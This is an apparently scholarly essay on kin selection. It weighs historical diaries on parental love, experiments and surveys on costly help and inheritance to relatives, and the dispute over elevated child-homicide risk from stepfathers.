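### What parents wrote about their children

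Pollock objected that her opponents had relied on sermons, paintings and books of advice, which show what people recommended or admired more than what they did. She read 496 published diaries and autobiographies by British and American writers, most of them born between 1500 and 1900, found 416 of them useful, and added 17 unpublished manuscripts. Ninety-eight of the diarists began writing as children. Only 6 per cent of the writers seem to have considered publication, so most weren't trying to impress the public.

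In every century, nearly all the parents who mentioned a child's illness were anxious about it. Many who lost a child were distraught. Nehemiah Wallington, a Puritan born in 1598, wrote after his young daughter died, "I forgot myself so much that I did offend God in it". His wife reproved him, saying that she gave the child back to God as freely as she had received it. When his three-year-old daughter Sarah wandered off, a neighbour brought her home, and he wrote of the "distractfull thoughts" that would otherwise have kept him from eating or sleeping.

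Religious parents in all four centuries described struggling to accept a child's death. They believed that God had only lent them the child and that they ought to submit when he took it back, but they found they couldn't. Their grief is more credible because their faith gave them a reason to play it down.

The earliest evidence is thinner and more mixed than Pollock's conclusion suggests. She has only 24 sources by people born in the sixteenth century. Among the diarists born before 1700 who lost a young child, 14 expressed grief or resignation and 8 recorded no emotion. But the silence of those eight is hard to interpret. One of them, Nicholas Assheton, laid his baby in the grave himself, and another noted that his daughter had lived for "six weeks, one day and seven houres". Editors also sometimes cut expressions of grief, as Pollock found when she compared some of the printed diaries with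 the manuscripts. The editor of one American diary left out the entry in which the writer called the deaths of his son and daughter a "bitter cup".

Parents did mourn babies less than older children. When the clergyman Ralph Josselin lost an infant son in the seventeenth century, he wrote "our affections not so wonted unto it", meaning that he and his wife hadn't yet grown used to the child. He was far more upset when his eight-year-old daughter died, and called her "a bundle of sweetness". Melesina Trench, born in 1768, wrote that losing her newborn daughter seemed like nothing compared with the death of her two-year-old son. Since the difference appears in every century, it doesn't show that affection for infants is modern. Josselin's use of "it" for his infant son doesn't show indifference either, because he also used the word for the daughter he mourned so deeply.

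Giving a dead child's name to a later sibling is also ambiguous evidence of how parents felt. They may have thought one child could replace another, or they may have wanted to keep alive the name of the dead child or of a grandfather.

One part of Pollock's argument can't support kin selection without circularity. To explain why the diaries she studied contain so little cruelty, she draws on sociobiology's account of what parental care is for and reasons that severe abuse is unlikely to have been common. Citing the lack of cruelty as evidence for the evolutionary theory would then mean relying on the theory to support itself. The passages on illness and death don't depend on this reasoning.

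### Parents who sent their children away

Wet-nursing is harder to explain away than portraits or names, because it put babies' lives at risk. Pollock thinks it was mostly confined to the upper classes, who could afford it. DeMause cites an estimate by the Paris chief of police that contradicts her, at least for Paris. The chief estimated that of the 21,000 children born there each year around 1780, 17,000 went to nurses in the country, two or three thousand went to nursery homes, and 700 had a wet-nurse at home. Their own mothers nursed only 700, or about one in thirty, so most of the families that sent their babies away can't have been rich.

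The figures show that sending babies away was normal in Paris, but they don't show how the parents felt. A mother who had to work may have had little choice. Better-off husbands often wanted to resume sex, which people believed would curdle a nursing mother's milk. DeMause is struck that Sir Simonds D'Ewes, an English gentleman who had already lost several sons at nurse, sent the next one out as well. The boy died, and D'Ewes mourned "our most sweet and tender infant". He evidently loved his son, even though he endangered him by sending him out to nurse. Parents who love a child want to protect it, but custom and the medical beliefs of the day affect what they think will protect it.

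Parents also abandoned children in large numbers, and foundling homes filled quickly wherever they opened. Shorter conceded that poverty drove some parents to it and that the separation was painful. The medievalist John Boswell made the fullest case for a kinder reading in *The Kindness of Strangers* (1988). He argued that parents in Roman and medieval Europe commonly left a child where others would find it, hoping that someone would bring it up, and that strangers often did. Some left tokens so that they could recognise the child later. On this reading, many parents abandoned a child because they thought it would do better elsewhere. Laws and stories about foundlings are better evidence of these hopes than of how many of the children survived. Boswell thought that the foundling hospitals of the later Middle Ages were deadly.

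English parents also sent older children to live and work in other households. What they gave up for these children suggests that they loved them, although an Italian visitor in the late fifteenth century attributed the practice to a "want of affection". Works in Progress reports that feeding a child took about 15 per cent of an average income. Children usually left at 13 or 14, just when they might have begun to earn more than they cost, and their parents, who generally paid for the apprenticeship, don't seem to have expected much in return. These sacrifices are better evidence than affectionate words, because Hamilton's rule concerns what helpers give up.

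### Beyond the diarists

Most diarists belonged to the middle classes, and people who wrote about their families may have been unusually attached to them. *Child Rearing and Childhood* concludes that the feelings of most peasants and labourers must remain largely conjecture. Medieval accounts of grief are also biased towards the upper classes, because nobody recorded how peasant mothers grieved. When Katherine, the disabled daughter of Henry III, died at the age of three, a chronicler wrote that the queen fell ill with sorrow.

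Court reports provide occasional evidence about poorer people. Pollock found 385 cases of cruelty to children, neglect or sexual abuse in *The Times* between 1785 and 1860, before Britain had a specific law against cruelty to children. In 1810 officers had great difficulty protecting a woman accused of beating her four-year-old daughter from "the fury of the women outside". The reports show that some parents were brutal and that their neighbours thought it outrageous, but they can't show how common either was.

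Hunter-gatherers are a better test of whether parental devotion depends on modern comfort. Melvin Konner studied infancy among the San of the Kalahari Desert in the 1970s. San mothers carried their babies for much of the day, nursed them several times an hour and responded quickly when they cried. They were this devoted even though roughly a fifth of San babies died in their first year, the kind of death rate that supposedly made European parents cold. Pollock cites Konner's work as evidence that even people who practise infanticide look after the children they keep.

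Grief is also very widespread. In 1976, Paul Rosenblatt and his colleagues compared ethnographers' accounts of mourning and found that people wept for their dead in 72 of the 73 societies they could rate. The exception was Bali, where people try to stay calm at a death. But the survey covered deaths of all kinds, and a society in which people weep for their parents might still expect them to bear the loss of a baby quietly. Nancy Scheper-Hughes described mothers in a Brazilian shanty town who bore such a loss quietly when they thought the baby was doomed.

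The psychoanalyst L. Bryce Boyer, whom deMause quotes, described Apache mothers of the mid-twentieth century as very tender with their babies and quick to feed them at any sign of distress. But he also reported that a great many gave away children they had been nursing lovingly a week before, and that some were openly delighted to be rid of the burden. This is one observer's account of a people who had lost most of their old way of life, but if it is right, a parent's tenderness doesn't guarantee lasting commitment.

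Parental love can therefore fairly be called "near-universal" if that means people in every well-studied society commonly become attached to the children they raise, but not if it means that every parent loves their children or that every newborn is loved. All three views predict such attachment, so finding it almost everywhere doesn't favour any of them. A better test is whether people's sacrifices depend on how closely they are related to those they help.

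## Whether costly help and inheritance follow relatedness

Researchers can't put anyone's relatives in danger, so the best-known study of costly help used imaginary emergencies. Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked students whom they would help in different situations. In some, lives were at stake, as when several people were asleep in a burning house and the student had time to save only one. In others, people needed an everyday favour, such as an errand. The researchers varied these people's kinship to the student, age, health and wealth. Students in both the United States and Japan took part, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding Altruism*.

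The students favoured close kin over distant kin, and kinship mattered more when a life was at stake. Some of their other preferences reversed between emergencies and everyday favours. In an emergency, they preferred to save people who were young, healthy or well off, and women who had not reached menopause over those who had. For everyday favours, they put sick people before healthy ones, poor people before rich ones, and small children and the very old before people of other ages.

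Hamilton's rule measures benefits in offspring, and saving a healthy woman of 25 will usually lead to more offspring than saving a sick woman of 60. The reversal makes it less likely that students were just giving the answers that sounded best, since few people expect to be admired for rescuing the rich first. But a student who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would also prefer the young and healthy, without considering reproduction.

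Whom people say they would help also depends on where they grew up. Wu, Cross and colleagues (2016) asked Taiwanese and European Americans whom they would help in life-or-death and everyday situations. The Taiwanese were more likely than the Americans to choose their mother over their spouse, sibling or child. People are equally related to their mother and their child, but the child has far more reproduction ahead, so Hamilton's rule favours helping the child. Feelings of obligation and closeness accounted for the difference between the two groups. Custom can therefore change whom people say they would save, at least when they don't have to act on their answer.

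### Help with a real cost

*Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people endured pain to earn money for themselves or a relative. Participants sat against a wall without a chair, keeping their thighs horizontal, for as long as they could. The position becomes more painful over time, especially after about 100 seconds. The longer a participant held it, the more money the experimenters sent to one person named beforehand. On different days this was the participant, a parent or sibling, a relative such as an aunt or nephew (*r* = 1/4), or a cousin. The experimenters randomised the order and chose only recipients aged 16 to 45 who lived elsewhere.

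In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students held the position longest for themselves, less long for parents and siblings, and even less long for relatives with a relatedness of 1/4. They held it at least as long for cousins as for relatives at 1/4, and the men held it longer for cousins. The second experiment, with 40 students in London, added a best friend and a children's charity. Effort rose with relatedness overall, but the students held the position about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves. Madsen and colleagues also ran the experiment among Zulu people in South Africa, and concluded that people in both cultures did more for closer relatives, though not in exact proportion to relatedness.

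The students endured real pain, but lasting 100 seconds earned a relative only £2 in the first experiment and £3.50 in the second, which could hardly affect anyone's reproduction. Randomising the order of the recipients also doesn't remove the other differences between relatives, such as that most people know their brother better than their cousin. The experiments therefore show that people will bear more pain for closer relatives, but not which feature of the relationship makes them do it.

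Friends are a useful comparison because people can be very close to them without being related. Stewart-Williams (2007), in *Altruism among kin vs. nonkin*, asked each of 295 psychology students about one person: a full sibling, a cousin, a close friend or an acquaintance. Students rated how much emotional support they had given that person in the past two months, and how much they had given help that was costlier, such as money, housing or care during an illness. They also rated their willingness to donate a kidney to the person or risk death to rescue them.

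Friends received more emotional support than anyone else, including siblings, and about as much of the costlier help as siblings did. For kidney donations and rescues, friends ranked about level with cousins, well below siblings. This pattern held after adjusting for how far away the person lived and how often the two were in touch.

Only the most demanding help in this study was hypothetical, so the final drop might reflect the change from remembering to imagining. The earlier drop is more reliable because students were reporting help they had given. Young adults generally say they feel closer to their friends than to their siblings. If closeness alone decided whom they helped, they should have kept helping friends more than siblings as the help became more demanding.

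### Fires, famine and kidneys

In 1973 a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man killed 50 people. The psychologist Jonathan Sime studied how 128 people in one part of the building had escaped. Few ran straight for the nearest exit. Families and groups of friends tended to leave together, and some families separated when the fire started searched for one another before leaving, at great risk to themselves.

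Sime's findings show that people don't forget their families in real danger, but not that they favour relatives in proportion to shared genes. Married couples and friends stayed together too. *Everyone for themselves*, a study of people who survived emergencies, describes two other explanations for this behaviour. People under threat may seek familiar company because it calms them, or they may keep following the ordinary rules of their social roles, such as a father's duty to look after his children. Researchers can also interview only survivors, who can't fully represent those who died looking for someone.

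Historical disasters allow a rough comparison between people with and without relatives nearby. Snow trapped the Donner Party, a group of 87 migrants, in the mountains of California in the winter of 1846–47, and about forty of them died. The anthropologist Donald Grayson found that members of large family groups tended to survive longer, while most of the young men travelling without relatives died. John McCullough and Elaine Barton found a similar advantage for colonists with relatives at Plymouth, in Massachusetts, where about half the settlers died in the first winter. Families may have shared food and nursed their sick relatives. But the lone men of the Donner Party also did much of the heaviest work, and men died at a higher rate than women, so their deaths may not be due only to a lack of relatives. The death rates are consistent with kin helping kin, but they aren't direct evidence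 of who gave what to whom.

In a 1981 study by Carl Fellner and John Marshall, 86 per cent of people were willing to give a kidney to their child, 67 per cent to a parent and 50 per cent to a sibling. Relatedness is 1/2 in all three cases, so something else must explain the differences. The greater willingness to give to a child fits Hamilton's rule, because children usually have the most reproduction ahead of them. But the rule would usually favour a sibling over an ageing parent, and more people were willing to give to a parent.

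In the early decades of transplantation nearly all living donors were genetic relatives, partly because doctors wanted a close tissue match. Better drugs later made a close match less important. In 1995 Paul Terasaki and his colleagues reported that 85 per cent of kidneys from spouses were still working after three years, compared with 82 per cent of kidneys from parents. Spouses and friends have since become common donors, and genetic relatives now make up fewer than half of living kidney donors in the United States. A few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger.

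Hamilton's rule can favour donating a kidney even to a distant relative. About three donors in ten thousand die from the operation. Suppose that donor and recipient would each expect two more children if healthy, and that the kidney restores only a tenth of the recipient's. The donor then loses 0.0006 expected children and the recipient gains 0.2. For a second cousin, whose relatedness is 1/32, *rb* is about 0.006, ten times the donor's loss. The rule would favour giving even if the donor's other risks were several times as large as the risk of death, but people seldom give kidneys to second cousins. Their reluctance is better explained by an old fear of being cut open, which was far more dangerous before modern surgery. People seem to rank their relatives roughly as the rule suggests, but to judge the risk of donating by feelings that evolved before there were hospitals.

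### What people leave in their wills

People who write wills give up nothing, because they will be dead when the money changes hands. But whatever they leave to one person can't go to the others, so a will shows how they rank their potential heirs. Martin Smith, Bradley Kish and Charles Crawford (1987) analysed the wills of 1,000 people in British Columbia and added up the shares.

| Heirs | *r* | Share of all estates |
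|---|---|---|
| Spouses | about 0 | 36.9% |
| Children | 1/2 | 38.6% |
| Siblings | 1/2 | 7.9% |
| Nieces and nephews | 1/4 | 5.1% |
| Grandchildren | 1/4 | 3.2% |
| Cousins | 1/8 | 0.6% |
| Non-relatives | 0 | 7.7% |

These shares fall much more steeply than relatedness does, although Madsen and colleagues describe them as broadly proportional to it. Relatives with a relatedness of 1/2 received 46.5 per cent, those at 1/4 received 8.3 per cent and cousins received 0.6 per cent, a ratio of about 78 to 14 to 1, whereas proportional giving would be 4 to 2 to 1. This doesn't contradict Hamilton's rule, which implies proportional division only under special assumptions about how fast the benefits diminish. Children also received almost five times as much as siblings, who are equally related, but most people who die of old age have elderly siblings, if any, while their children may still be raising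 families.

Debra Judge and Sarah Hrdy (1992) studied estates left in Sacramento, California, between 1890 and 1984, and found that spouses and children again received most of the property. Webster, Cottrell and colleagues (2012) reviewed these and later studies in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* and reported that people consistently leave larger shares to close kin than to distant kin or non-kin. People do the same in experiments that simulate writing a will.

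If relatedness alone determined inheritance, spouses would get nothing, so the money left to them is harder to explain. The 36.9 per cent is an average that includes people who were single or already widowed, so a surviving spouse typically received far more.

Dyble, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inclusive fitness for in-laws*, resolve part of the puzzle by asking whose children a recipient will have. They define a coefficient of shared reproductive interest, *s*, as the helper's relatedness to the recipient's future children divided by the helper's relatedness to her own children, which is 1/2. Selection favours help when *sb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. If a woman's husband is faithful, his future children will also be hers, so *s* is 1 for him even though their relatedness, *r*, is 0. Her brother's wife will have children related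 to her by 1/4, so *s* is 1/2 for the sister-in-law, the same as for the brother. Her husband's sister will have children unrelated to her, so *s* is 0.

This explains why selection could favour devotion between young couples who have children together. It explains less about a man of 80 who leaves his estate to a wife of 78, since they won't have any more children. She may spend it on the children and grandchildren they share, and eventually leave them the rest. But a surviving spouse may also remarry and spend it on someone else's family. This risk is greater with a widower, because men can have children at a later age than women. The Sacramento estates fit this reasoning, because husbands tended to leave everything to their wives, while wives more often left property directly to their children.

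People may also provide for a spouse because the couple earned the money together, because the law in many places protects the survivor's share, or because they love their spouse and want them to be comfortable. On the proxy view, that love evolved because it helped couples raise their children, and it continues after the children have grown up. This easily explains why a man would leave everything to a childless widow, which is hard to explain if he was trying to benefit his genes.

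Parents also usually divide their property equally among their children. Wilhelm (1996) found that more than two-thirds of wealthy American parents left their children exactly equal shares. A parent is equally related to each child, so equal division is best under the rule when the children are in similar positions and each extra dollar helps a child less than the one before. But often one child is poorer or has a larger family, and would gain more from an extra thousand dollars. Under the rule, the parent would then leave that child more.

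Parents may adjust for differences in their children's means while they are alive. Kathleen McGarry (1999) found that American parents gave more during their lifetimes to their less well-off children, even though most planned to leave equal bequests. A will is also a last and fairly public statement of how a parent regarded each child, and an unequal one can cause quarrels that stop the children from helping each other. These are good reasons to leave equal bequests, though a parent who only wanted to be fair would do the same. In some societies, custom instead favours sons or the eldest child.

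Parents' preference for equal bequests weakens when the children are not all their own. Marco Francesconi, Robert Pollak and Domenico Tabasso found that older Americans with stepchildren were much more likely to plan unequal bequests. Parents who had lost contact with a genetic child were also much more likely to do so, which suggests that the personal relationship matters as well as genetic relatedness.

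### Farm work and gifts of money

Among the Mosuo, an ethnic group in southwest China, households form around women and their brothers. Traditionally a man visits his partner at night and returns in the morning to his mother's household, where he helps bring up his sisters' children. At planting and harvest, members of different households work on one another's farms. Thomas, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages*, recorded who was working where during three seasons in five villages. They compared this with the family trees of 770 households, which gave 128,082 possible pairings of a helping household with a receiving one.

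Relatedness between households was the strongest predictor of help. People mostly helped their neighbours, but they were willing to travel further for relatives. They were also more likely to work for a household where a sexual partner or child of someone in their own household lived. Households tended to help those that had helped them, but past help mattered less between close kin.

The evidence on benefit was much weaker. Households with more young children per adult were less likely to receive help, and poorer households received less than richer ones. Thomas and colleagues write in their summary that households tended to help kin in need, but the effect was small and uncertain, and they list the prediction as unsupported. The Mosuo results therefore support the relatedness part of Hamilton's rule but don't show that help went where it would do the most good. They also can't rule out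 the nurture view, because Mosuo households sometimes split, and relatives who now farm separately may have grown up in the same household.

Thomas and colleagues also had villagers play a game in which they gave 15 yuan to one to three people of their choice. Households were slightly more likely to work for people they had given money to. By contrast, Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, found that generosity in economic games was a poor guide to how much the Tsimane of Bolivia shared food and labour. A game in which people name their recipients may measure existing relationships better than one that measures general generosity, but observed labour is better evidence than either.

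The largest study of real financial help, *Evolutionary Influences on Assistance to Kin* (Cherlin, 2023), used a national US survey that has followed the same families and their descendants since 1968. From 1985 to 2019, respondents reported whether they had given money to help support anyone living elsewhere. About a third had ever given money to their children and 18 per cent to their parents. Of nearly 38,000 people, 2,907 had helped a sibling, 836 a niece or nephew and 320 a cousin.

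People usually have more cousins than siblings, which makes the pattern more striking. If women have two children on average, a person can expect about two siblings, four nieces and nephews and eight cousins. Dividing the number of givers by these figures produces a ratio of roughly 36 to 5 to 1, again far steeper than the 4 to 2 to 1 ratio of relatedness. The calculation is crude because the survey counted spouses' relatives too, grouped half-siblings and stepsiblings with full siblings, and didn't record the amounts.

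Cherlin thinks the most informative comparison is between nieces or nephews and cousins. American custom strongly encourages people to help their parents and children, and siblings grow up together, so sociologists would expect people to favor these relatives anyway. He could find no sociological explanation for the preference for nieces and nephews over cousins, but there are plausible ones. A niece is the child of someone the giver grew up with, and paying for her textbooks also helps her parents. She is also usually younger than the giver and more likely to be short of money than a cousin of the giver's age.

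The order was the same among black, Hispanic and white Americans, although black Americans were more likely than the others to help each kind of relative. Cherlin attributes such differences in the amount of help to culture and social conditions. He argues only that evolution partly explains the order.

### Closeness, reciprocity and norms

Josephine Korchmaros and David Kenny proposed that people help close relatives more because they feel emotionally closer to them. In their data, emotional closeness accounted for part of the link between relatedness and willingness to help. In *Going That Extra Mile*, Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013) tested the idea with travel, which takes time and money. They asked 355 people in Germany and the Netherlands about 4,867 genetic relatives who lived elsewhere. For each relative, participants reported how long the journey took, when they had last met and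 how close they felt, on a scale up to 10.

People travelled further to keep in regular contact with closer relatives. Once the researchers held emotional closeness constant, most of the differences among aunts, cousins and other more distant kin disappeared. But people still travelled further for parents, children and siblings than for anyone else to whom they felt equally close. This remaining effect is sometimes called the kinship premium. It might reflect a concern for relatedness, a sense of duty, or a habit left over from living together. A single rating is also a crude measure of closeness, since a man may rate both his mother and his favourite aunt 8 out of 10 and still feel differently about them.

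The explanation that people help relatives because they feel emotionally close to them competes with the idea that people care about relatedness directly. It is compatible with kin selection, which may work through such feelings.

Reciprocity is a more serious rival explanation, since people could favour relatives who are likely to return the help. Ziker and Schnegg (2005) found that among Siberian households that fed each other in turn, closer relatives did so more often, so kinship and exchange can be hard to separate. On an Ache reservation in Paraguay, households sent food to those that produced less relative to their needs, whether or not they were kin, and the amounts given and received tended to match. Stewart-Williams also found that students' help to siblings and cousins matched the help they received about as closely as it did with friends. Reciprocity explains much everyday sharing,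 even within families, but it can't explain money left in a will, and it doesn't easily explain why close Mosuo kin worked for households that hadn't worked for them.

People may also help relatives because others expect it. Stewart-Williams replies that norms could explain any pattern after the fact, so anyone who appeals to a norm needs separate evidence of it. Korchmaros and Kenny offered some when they found that people's sense of obligation favoured kin over non-kin more strongly in life-or-death situations than in everyday ones. But as Stewart-Williams points out, the feeling of obligation may be part of an evolved disposition to help kin.

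In *Socially Enforced Nepotism*, Jones (2016) argues that norms and kin selection can work together. He distinguishes help that comes from personal attachment, which goes mainly to close kin, from help that people give because their community expects it, which may extend to very distant kin. In his simplest model, one of three brothers needs help. If the other two decide separately, each should help when half the benefit to the brother in need exceeds what the helper gives up. Now suppose a gene makes each willing to give extra help only if the other does too. The benefit is still weighted by 1/2 when the gene is very rare, but the weight rises to as much as 7/10 as the gene becomes common. A brother acting alone should not give up one unit to provide 1.6, since half of 1.6 is 0.8. When both brothers give on this condition and the weight is 7/10, the same gift is worth making, because 0.7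 × 1.6 is 1.12.

In larger groups, Jones's model replaces this agreement with reputation. People who help the weak gain a good reputation, and others reward them for it. Selection can then favour much more generosity to kin than Hamilton's rule predicts for individuals acting alone. If human kinship evolved this way, a man might travel far to help a distant clansman because he cares about his own reputation, while feeling little for the clansman. His help would still serve his inclusive fitness.

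## Whether stepchildren are at greater risk, and why

A stepfather may raise a child for years without being related to it. Comparing him with a genetic father in the same role tests whether relatedness affects care more directly than comparing what people leave to their children and their cousins. In 1980 the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson proposed that stepparents would, on average, feel less for a child than genetic parents do and would mistreat it more often. Their review *The “Cinderella effect”* gathers supporting evidence from several countries. Researchers still disagree about the size and cause of the effect, which is the higher rate of maltreatment among stepchildren and is named after the fairy tale.

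Most stepparents harm no one. Daly and Wilson found one of the largest effects in Canada between 1974 and 1990, but even there, stepfathers beat to death fewer than one in 3,000 of their stepchildren under five each year.

### Why weaker affection might lead to violence

Daly and Wilson hypothesize that parental feeling evolved to vary with a child's relatedness, prospects and need, a pattern they call discriminative parental solicitude. Small children scream, break things and keep adults awake, and love helps parents put up with it. A stepparent who feels less love is less restrained when angry.

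The hypothesis doesn't imply that people evolved to kill stepchildren, though males of some other species apparently did evolve to kill their predecessors' young. In the 1970s Sarah Hrdy studied Hanuman langurs, monkeys that live in troops with one breeding male. When a new male took over a troop, nursing infants soon disappeared, and witnesses saw a few of the attacks. A mother who loses her infant becomes fertile again sooner, so the new male can father her next infant before a rival ousts him.

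Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, explain why they reject this account for humans. Killing a stepchild is rare in every society, and nobody has shown that it ever raised the killer's fitness. Where there were no police, the killer risked revenge from the child's relatives. The killings are also very inefficient, because post-mortems often reveal weeks or months of earlier injuries, and an injured child needs more care from the couple. Daly and Perry therefore regard the killings as a harmful by-product of weaker affection.

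On this account, the feelings of fathers and stepfathers toward children overlap heavily, and killings come from the extreme end of the range. A modest difference in the average can then produce a very large difference at the extreme. In the Canadian data, genetic fathers beat to death 2.6 children under five per million each year and stepfathers 321.6, more than 120 times as many. Suppose that patience with a child follows a normal curve in both groups, and that only men below some very low level kill. A difference of 1.1 standard deviations between the averages would produce that ratio, and a difference of only 0.4 would produce a ratio of six. Real temperaments may not follow a normal curve so far from the average, but the example shows why a huge ratio of killings needn't mean that ordinary stepfathers are very different from ordinary fathers.

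### How the risk depends on the number of stepfathers

Officials might notice or record abuse more readily when a stepparent is responsible. The philosopher David Buller argued in 2005 that this bias could explain all the evidence. Daly and Wilson dispute this in *Reply to David Buller*. Their strongest argument against it is that stepparents are more over-represented in cases of severe harm than in milder ones, even though severe harm is harder to overlook (*An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination*, Daly and Wilson, 2001). Killings are the best test, because the authorities detect nearly all child deaths and investigate suspicious ones.

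In England and Wales between 1977 and 1990, genetic fathers killed 247 children under five and stepfathers killed 131, a ratio of 1.89 to 1. To compare the risks, we also need to know how many children lived with each kind of father. According to an analysis of a 1985 household survey, 84 per cent of children under five lived with both natural parents and 5 per cent with their mother and a stepfather, a ratio of 16.8 to 1. Dividing 16.8 by 1.89 gives 8.9, so a child under five was about nine times as likely to be killed by the man in the house if he was a stepfather rather than the genetic father.

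However, the survey had counted some genetic fathers as stepfathers because they married the mother after the child was born. Daly and Wilson later put the true share of stepfathers below 1 per cent. The same number of killings by fewer stepfathers implies a much greater risk.

| Children under five assumed to live with a stepfather | Genetic fathers per stepfather | Relative risk to stepchildren |
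|---|---|---|
| 5% (1985 survey) | 16.8 | 9 |
| 1.77% (average of three later surveys) | 55.5 | 29 |
| 1% (Daly and Wilson's upper limit) | 99 | 52 |

Genetic fathers committed 117 fatal beatings and stepfathers committed 103. If 1 per cent of the children had stepfathers, the relative risk for fatal beatings alone would be about 87. Daly and Wilson state that it was well over 100, which requires a share below 1 per cent, but they cite no exact figure for that share.

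Children's ages also affect the comparison. Hardly any newborns have a stepfather, but the share grows by about one percentage point a year through most of childhood. Since many victims are babies, comparing them with children of all ages makes stepfathers look safer than they are. Hans Temrin and two colleagues made this mistake in 2000, when they reported that Swedish stepchildren were at no extra risk. Daly and Wilson recalculated the figures for children aged one to four and found that stepparents killed at 8.4 times the rate of genetic parents. But that figure is based on only four children killed by stepparents, so one more or one fewer would have changed it considerably.

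### The dispute over England and Wales

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2019), in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, repeated the British calculation with police records from 2000 to 2015. Genetic fathers had killed 176 children under five and stepfathers had killed 50. Three large surveys gave a better estimate of the share of young children who lived with stepfathers, the 1.77 per cent in the table. On these figures, the risk to young stepchildren was about 16 times that to genetic children.

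Nobes and colleagues then pointed out a mismatch that earlier researchers had missed. The surveys counted only stepfathers who lived with the child, but the police records also included men who didn't. An officer might record a mother's casual boyfriend as a stepfather because the form had no better category. When Nobes and colleagues counted only men who lived with the child, the relative risk fell to 11.

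Stepfathers are also younger than genetic fathers on average, and younger men in both groups are more likely to kill a child. Among men who had killed a child under five they lived with, stepfathers averaged about 25 years old and genetic fathers 29. Adjusting for age reduced the relative risk to about six. This estimate is based on 66 killings, 11 of them by stepfathers, and its margin of error runs from about three to twelve.

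Stepfathers who lived with a child over four were no more likely to kill it than genetic fathers were. Nobes and colleagues count this against Daly and Wilson, because a child doesn't become more closely related to its stepfather as it grows up. But the finding depends on 27 killings, only three of them by stepfathers, and is compatible with stepfathers posing anything from a third of the risk that genetic fathers do to more than three times that risk. Older children are also harder to kill in a fit of temper. Stepfathers and genetic fathers together beat to death only one child over four in the 16 years, so we can't learn much from killings about how often men lost their tempers with children of that age.

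Nobes and colleagues suggest instead that a man is most dangerous during his first year with a child, before he has bonded with it. Genetic fathers committed 111 of their 176 killings before the child's first birthday. Stepfathers killed 11 children under one. They also killed 21 of the 43 one-year-olds who died, although only about 1.5 per cent of the fathers living with one-year-olds were stepfathers. By a child's first birthday, its genetic father has usually known it for a year, whereas a stepfather may have just moved in. The police records don't include how long each man had known the child, so the researchers couldn't test this properly.

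In *“Cinderella Effects” in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large*, Daly (2022) called the new analysis useful but accused Nobes and colleagues of making factual errors and misrepresenting earlier research. He maintained that stepfathers in several countries, including Britain, fatally batter small children at 100 or more times the rate of genetic fathers. Nobes (2023) replied in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”* that Daly had largely accepted the lower estimates without admitting what they implied for his own figures. Nobes agreed that young stepchildren are at greater risk, but thought the men's ages and other differences between the families probably explain most or all of the extra risk.

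The two sides are partly estimating different things. Daly's figure is for fatal batterings, whereas the figure of six is for all killings by men who lived with the child. In the 2000–2015 records, stepfathers who killed a young child were twice as likely as genetic fathers who did so to have hit or kicked the child to death. Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that this implies a relative risk of more than 32 for fatal beatings, before adjusting for age or residence. They add that the figure might have approached Daly's in the 1970s and 1980s, because killings of young children by stepfathers had since fallen by 62 per cent, but those by genetic fathers by only 29 per cent. If so, the effect shrank within a generation, and relatedness can't explain the decline because it hadn't changed.

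Boyfriends who lived elsewhere can't explain the Canadian result either, because Daly and Wilson excluded them. They also checked whether the danger came only from men who hadn't married the mother. Married stepfathers beat young children to death at about 40 times the rate of married genetic fathers, and unmarried stepfathers at about 19 times the rate of unmarried genetic fathers. Marital status therefore accounts for much of the overall ratio of more than 120, but far from all of it. This analysis included only six killings by married stepfathers and didn't adjust for the men's ages.

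### What kind of men become stepfathers

Men aren't assigned to stepfamilies at random. A man with a violent temper is more likely to have lost his first family, and may then become a stepfather in another. If such men are common among stepfathers, they will raise the rate at which stepfathers kill stepchildren, even if relatedness has no effect on how anyone feels about a child.

In *Paternal Filicide in Sweden*, Temrin (2024) returned to the Swedish records, this time covering every solved killing of a child under 15 by a father or stepfather from 1965 to 2009. He used police investigations, court documents and psychiatric reports to classify the circumstances. He classed a killing as arising from a conflict with the child if, for example, the man was trying to punish the child or stop the child crying.

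| The man who killed the child | Children in this situation | Children killed | Rate compared with two-parent families | Killed in a conflict with the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic father living with the mother | 1,165,468 | 114 | 1 | 15 |
| Single genetic father | 24,176 | 13 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Stepfather | 71,101 | 15 | 2.2 | 8 |
| Genetic father living elsewhere | 172,638 | 32 | 1.9 | 1 |

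Children living with a single genetic father were at the greatest risk of being killed. Among children under five, the risk was ten times as high with single fathers as in two-parent families, and almost six times as high with stepfathers. Family circumstances can therefore raise the rate of killing even when the parent is genetically related to the child.

But most of these killings had little to do with how the man felt about the child. In 59 per cent of the cases with enough information, the man was in conflict with the mother, often over a separation. Of the genetic fathers who killed, 63 per cent also killed themselves or tried to, compared with 14 per cent of the stepfathers. Daly and Wilson's hypothesis concerns men who lose their temper with a child, and only stepfathers were over-represented in killings of that kind. Stepfathers committed them at nearly nine times the rate of fathers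 in two-parent families. The ratio would be about six if the two-parent cases with too little information to classify were like the rest.

Temrin also found signs of a selection effect, meaning that men prone to violence or other problems are more likely to become stepfathers. Six of the ten stepfathers whose records he could check already had a conviction for violence against adults, compared with 11 of the 63 genetic fathers. In the Swedish population as a whole, 7.8 per cent of stepfathers, 7.7 per cent of single fathers and 3.5 per cent of fathers in two-parent families had such a conviction. Drug convictions followed a similar pattern. Anxiety and related problems were most common among single fathers, followed by stepfathers and then fathers in two-parent families.

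The difference in violent convictions would explain the most if only convicted men ever killed a child. Stepfathers would then kill 7.8/3.5 = 2.2 times as often as fathers in two-parent families. That would account for the whole Swedish excess among children under 15, but not for the excess in conflicts with the child or among children under five. However, a conviction is a crude sign of a violent temper, and men who move in with the mother of a baby may differ from other fathers more than stepfathers in general do.

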